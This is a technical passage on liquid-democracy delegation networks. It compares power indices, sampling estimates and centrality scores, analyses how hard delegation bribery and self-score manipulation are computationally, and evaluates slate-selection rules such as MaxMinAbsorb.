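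The first term on the right side covers groups without *j*. The *tⱼ* − 1 people behind *j* can then be in or out of the group, since their votes don't count either way. The second term covers groups with *j*, who adds *wⱼ* votes. The counts for the four-voter chain are as follows.

| Voters considered | 0 votes | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | | |
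| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| 1 to 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 to 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a quota of three, two groups win. Both need voter 4, so voter 4's measure is 2/8, as before. The method scores a delegator by treating everyone on that person's path as present and lowering the quota by the votes they supply.

The running time for one voter grows with *n*² × *w*² for the Banzhaf measure and *n*⁴ × *w*² for the Shapley-Shubik value, where *w* is the largest starting weight. The Shapley-Shubik computation takes longer because it must also track group sizes. In an assembly of 1,000 people with one vote each, the Banzhaf measure takes roughly a million steps per person. In a DAO where the largest holder has a million tokens, the factor *w*² alone is a trillion.

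Grossi and colleagues' claim that the delegative Banzhaf measure is intractable holds for arbitrary weights but not for LiquidFeedback, where everyone starts with one vote.

Colley and colleagues prove that the measure that treats delegations as unknown remains #P-hard to compute even when weights are small. They build a game in which voter *s* is a dictator. Another voter, *t*, can then change the result only if *s*'s vote passes through *t*, so *t*'s score depends on how many routes lead from *s* to *t*, and counting routes in a network is #P-hard. With small weights, their method is fast only in special cases, such as when anyone may delegate to anyone or when there is a fixed list of proxies who always vote.

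### Estimating power by sampling

A platform can avoid the exact count by testing random groups. Bachrach, Markakis and colleagues (2009), in *Approximating power indices*, flip a coin for each of the other voters to form a group, check whether the voter can swing it, and repeat. The share of groups that the voter can swing estimates the Banzhaf measure. For the Shapley-Shubik index, they draw random orderings instead. The estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples *k* satisfies

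$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the number of voters. For 95% confidence, keeping the error to at most 0.05 takes 738 samples, 0.01 takes about 18,400 and 0.001 takes about 1.8 million. In tests on games with 10 to 13 voters, Bachrach and colleagues usually needed about a quarter of the prescribed number.

Each random ordering has exactly one pivotal voter, so the same sample of orderings can be used to estimate every voter's Shapley-Shubik value. Estimating the values of 10,000 members to within 0.01 takes about 64,500 orderings, which an ordinary computer can process in seconds. Ushioda and colleagues cut this to about 19,000, regardless of the number of voters, by counting a single ordering toward several voters' values. They can do this because a heavier voter who swaps places with the pivotal voter becomes pivotal. The method requires sorting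 voters by weight, so it works for the endpoint game but not for a delegative game that can't be represented by weights.

The weakness of sampling is that its error is a fixed amount, not a percentage of the score. Among 10,000 members the average Shapley-Shubik value is 0.0001, so an error of 0.01 is far larger than nearly everyone's score. Sampling can find the few delegates with a large share of the power, but it can't put ordinary members in order. The simulations by Colley and colleagues have the same problem on a smaller scale. With 5,000 samples per network, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.019, while all the scores on their small-world networks lay within 0.065 of each other. The typical error is nearer 0.004, which is still enough to change the order of members with similar scores.

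### One pass for centrality

If nobody has more than one delegate and there are no cycles, four steps give everyone's network score:

1. Give every voter a score of 1, or their stake if stakes differ.
2. Pick a voter whose direct delegators are all finished. Voters without delegators qualify at once.
3. Add α times that voter's score to their delegate's score, and mark the voter as finished.
4. Repeat until no one is left.

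Each delegation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the eight-voter network needs six of each. A cycle stops the procedure, because each member's score depends on the others'. Random walk decay can handle a cycle in two passes. The first totals the votes that can reach one member, and the second calculates each remaining member's score from the previous member's.

Updating the scores also takes little computation. When someone changes delegate, scores change only for people further along the old and new routes, whereas a power index can change for everyone.

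This makes centrality the easier choice for a live display, and members can check their own scores by hand, but I don't think that settles which measure to use. Organisations worry about the large delegates, and sampling estimates their power well enough in seconds. If a platform wants to know who can force a vote through, computing time is not a good reason to publish expected voting weight instead of a power index.

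### Bribing people to change their delegations

Someone who wants a particular member to gain or lose power could pay or persuade others to delegate differently. D'Angelo and colleagues study a briber who wants to push one voter's delegative Banzhaf measure or Shapley-Shubik value past a target. The briber may change at most *k* delegations, and a network limits who may delegate to whom.

Lowering a voter's score by bribery is NP-complete even if everyone has one vote. In the delegative game, a voter who is too far from the end of a delegation chain has no power. The proof sets the quota so high that the briber can reduce the victim's score to zero only by arranging everyone else in a single chain ahead of the victim. This amounts to finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once, which is a classic hard problem. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can even come within a fixed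 factor of the lowest achievable score, because it would have to determine whether that score is zero.

Raising a score is just as hard to approximate, even on a tree. Suppose a proposal needs 33 votes and the target has one. One voter holds 24 votes, and another, V, holds 9 of their own. Three more voters, with 3, 5 and 6 votes, all delegate to V. At first the target's vote can never change the outcome. If the briber persuades the voters with 3 and 5 to vote directly, they and the voter with 24 have 32 votes together, so the target's vote can be decisive and its score rises from 0 to 1/16. No other pair works, because the freed votes must add up to exactly eight. With hundreds of voters, finding such a combination is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

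If anyone may delegate to anyone, D'Angelo and colleagues' greedy method makes the endpoint with the most votes delegate to the target, then the next largest, until the budget runs out. If the target currently delegates and the budget allows at least two changes, the first change makes the target vote directly. The method guarantees at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the best possible Banzhaf measure, or 1/*n*! of the best Shapley-Shubik value. These guarantees are extremely weak. The Banzhaf measure is always a multiple of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so the Banzhaf guarantee means only that the target will get some power if any is available.

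The eight-voter network, with a quota of five, shows how far off the greedy choice can be.

| Single change | Votes that can reach B, including B's own | B's delegative Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 14/128 |
| A delegates to B (greedy choice) | 8 | 18/128 |
| a3 delegates to B instead of a4 | 6 | 35/128 |

Winning over a3 gives B fewer votes but nearly twice the power, because the votes reach B by a shorter route and A's remaining votes can join B's without passing through it.

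### Why hardness is weak protection

The same example shows why these theorems are not a reliable source of security. Each of the eight voters has seven alternatives to their current choice, so there are at most 56 single changes, and a laptop can try them all almost instantly. Hardness results describe the worst cases as networks grow, but a briber may face an easy case and can settle for any bribe that works, even if it isn't the best one.

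Some of the hardness also comes from calculating the index rather than from bribery. The proof that lowering a score is hard on a tree gives the briber a budget of zero, so the only difficulty is the calculation. A briber who estimates power by sampling, or who counts votes instead, avoids much of this difficulty.

A practical briber would probably count votes. If anyone may delegate to anyone, the briber can easily gather the most votes for an endpoint by winning over the largest other endpoints. With limits on who may delegate to whom, D'Angelo and colleagues show that the problem is also NP-complete, and that no fast method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best result unless P = NP. But they also give an efficient method for cases where the target is only a few votes short. The difficulty of the computation therefore offers the least protection when a delegate is just below the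 quota, which is the case an organisation should fear most.

Results also depend on the model. *Who won?* (2022) uses a model close to one in which voters name several possible delegates, and finds that its version of delegation bribery can be solved quickly.

A briber does not have this difficulty with centrality. B's best single recruit is the person outside B's own network with the highest score, and the platform may well have published the scores.

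Organisers with good intentions also face an NP-hard problem. D'Angelo and colleagues study how to arrange delegations, with a fixed number of endpoints, so that the weakest voter has as much power as possible.

### Raising one's own score

A member can also try to improve their own position without bribing anybody, which is easy under PageRank. In the eight-voter network with α = 0.9, A leads with 4.1 and B has 2.8. If B delegates back to b1, the resulting cycle multiplies B's score by 1/(1 − α²), raising it to 14.7. A can respond by delegating back to a4, which raises A's score to 21.6. On a platform where delegations can be suspended, neither of them gives up anything by doing this.

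Random walk decay leaves both scores unchanged because it ignores a person's own delegation. A platform that published the delegative Banzhaf measure would create the opposite incentive, rewarding members for not delegating. With a quota of five, a1 scores 4/128 at the far end of A's chain and 13/128 after withdrawing the delegation and voting directly.

Random walk decay removes voters' incentive to manipulate their own scores, but not their incentive to improve their rank by lowering a rival's score. At α = 0.5, for example, B ranks first, A second and a4 third. If a4 stops delegating to A, A's score drops to 1 and a4 moves up to second place with an unchanged score. This matters if the top few places carry a prize, such as a seat on a panel.

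### Choosing a slate

Grossi and colleagues suggest using delegations to choose a slate of *k* members to represent the organisation together, for example on a discussion panel. Choosing the *k* members with the highest scores can fail badly. In a chain of 12 voters with three seats to fill, this method selects voters 10, 11 and 12, even though 10 and 11 had already entrusted their votes to 12.

Their rule, MaxMinAbsorb, treats each person on the slate as keeping the votes that arrive instead of passing them on. For any possible slate *S*, it removes the outgoing delegations of everyone in *S*, scores each member in the network that remains, and notes the lowest score. It then selects the slate whose lowest score is highest:

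$$\max_{|S| = k} \; \min_{i \in S} \; F_{G - E^+(S)}(i)$$

Here *F* is PageRank and *G* − *E*⁺(*S*) is the network without those delegations. Grossi and colleagues let α approach 1, so with single delegates the score is the number of votes a member keeps, including their own.

| Slate in a chain of 12 | Votes each member keeps | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | 10, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4, 8, 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 4 |

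For a chain of *n* voters and *k* seats, where *k* divides *n*, the rule selects voters *n*/*k*, 2*n*/*k* and so on up to *n*.

Letting α approach 1 fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which argues that distant support should count for less. It also creates ties. In the eight-voter network with two seats, the slates {A, B}, {B, a4} and {B, a3} all have a lowest score of 3, whereas at α = 0.5 the slate {A, B} wins outright.

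Grossi and colleagues prove a fairness property called Clique-Entitlement. A clique, a group whose members all delegate to one another, must get at least its share of the seats, rounded down, if it has no links to the rest of the network. Such a clique of 30 in an organisation of 100 is entitled to three seats out of ten. If it had only two, each of its representatives would keep 15 votes, while the other eight would share at most 70, so at least one of them would have 8.75 or fewer. Giving that person's seat to the clique would give it three representatives with 10 votes each.

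Ties complicate this too. If the other 70 people form two chains of eight and six chains of nine, slates with two clique members and slates with three both have a lowest score of 8, so the guarantee needs a tie-break in the clique's favour.

The property guarantees very little on a platform like LiquidFeedback, however. If each member has one delegate, the largest possible clique is two members who name each other, and they are entitled to a seat only if the slate includes at least half the membership.

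*Proportional Selection in Networks* (Papasotiropoulos, Skibski and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules with a stronger guarantee that does cover single delegates. Each voter gets an equal budget, and voters pool their budgets to buy seats for people their votes can reach. If a group is large enough for three seats and its members' votes can all reach the same three people, at least three of the people within the group's reach get seats. Choosing the people with the highest scores satisfies neither guarantee. In a network of 115 American college football teams linked by the games they played, the eight highest Katz scores came from only four conferences, while the budget method never took more than one team from a conference.

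On a chain, though, the budget method fills the seats from the end, just as choosing the highest scorers would, because everyone's vote can reach the last few voters. That may be right for choosing moderators, since the most trusted people are the obvious candidates. MaxMinAbsorb seems better for a panel meant to cover the membership, because it doesn't seat people whose chosen delegate already speaks for nearly all the same voters.

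MaxMinAbsorb is easy to compute when each voter has at most one delegate. The algorithm sets a target, such as four votes per seat, and works up from the voters without delegators, awarding a seat whenever four unclaimed votes have accumulated. In the chain of 12, a target of four fills three seats and a target of five fills only two, so four is the best possible. If there is a cycle, the algorithm tries cutting it at each member in turn.

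When members may name several delegates, the problem becomes NP-hard. Grossi and colleagues show that a fast method for solving it could also find the largest set of people in a network with no two linked, a problem already known to be hard. For each link, they add extra members who receive delegations only from the two linked people. These extra members keep some support only if at least one of the two stays off the slate. The budget method remains fast with several delegates, but Grossi and colleagues leave open whether any fast rule can keep the properties of MaxMinAbsorb in this case.
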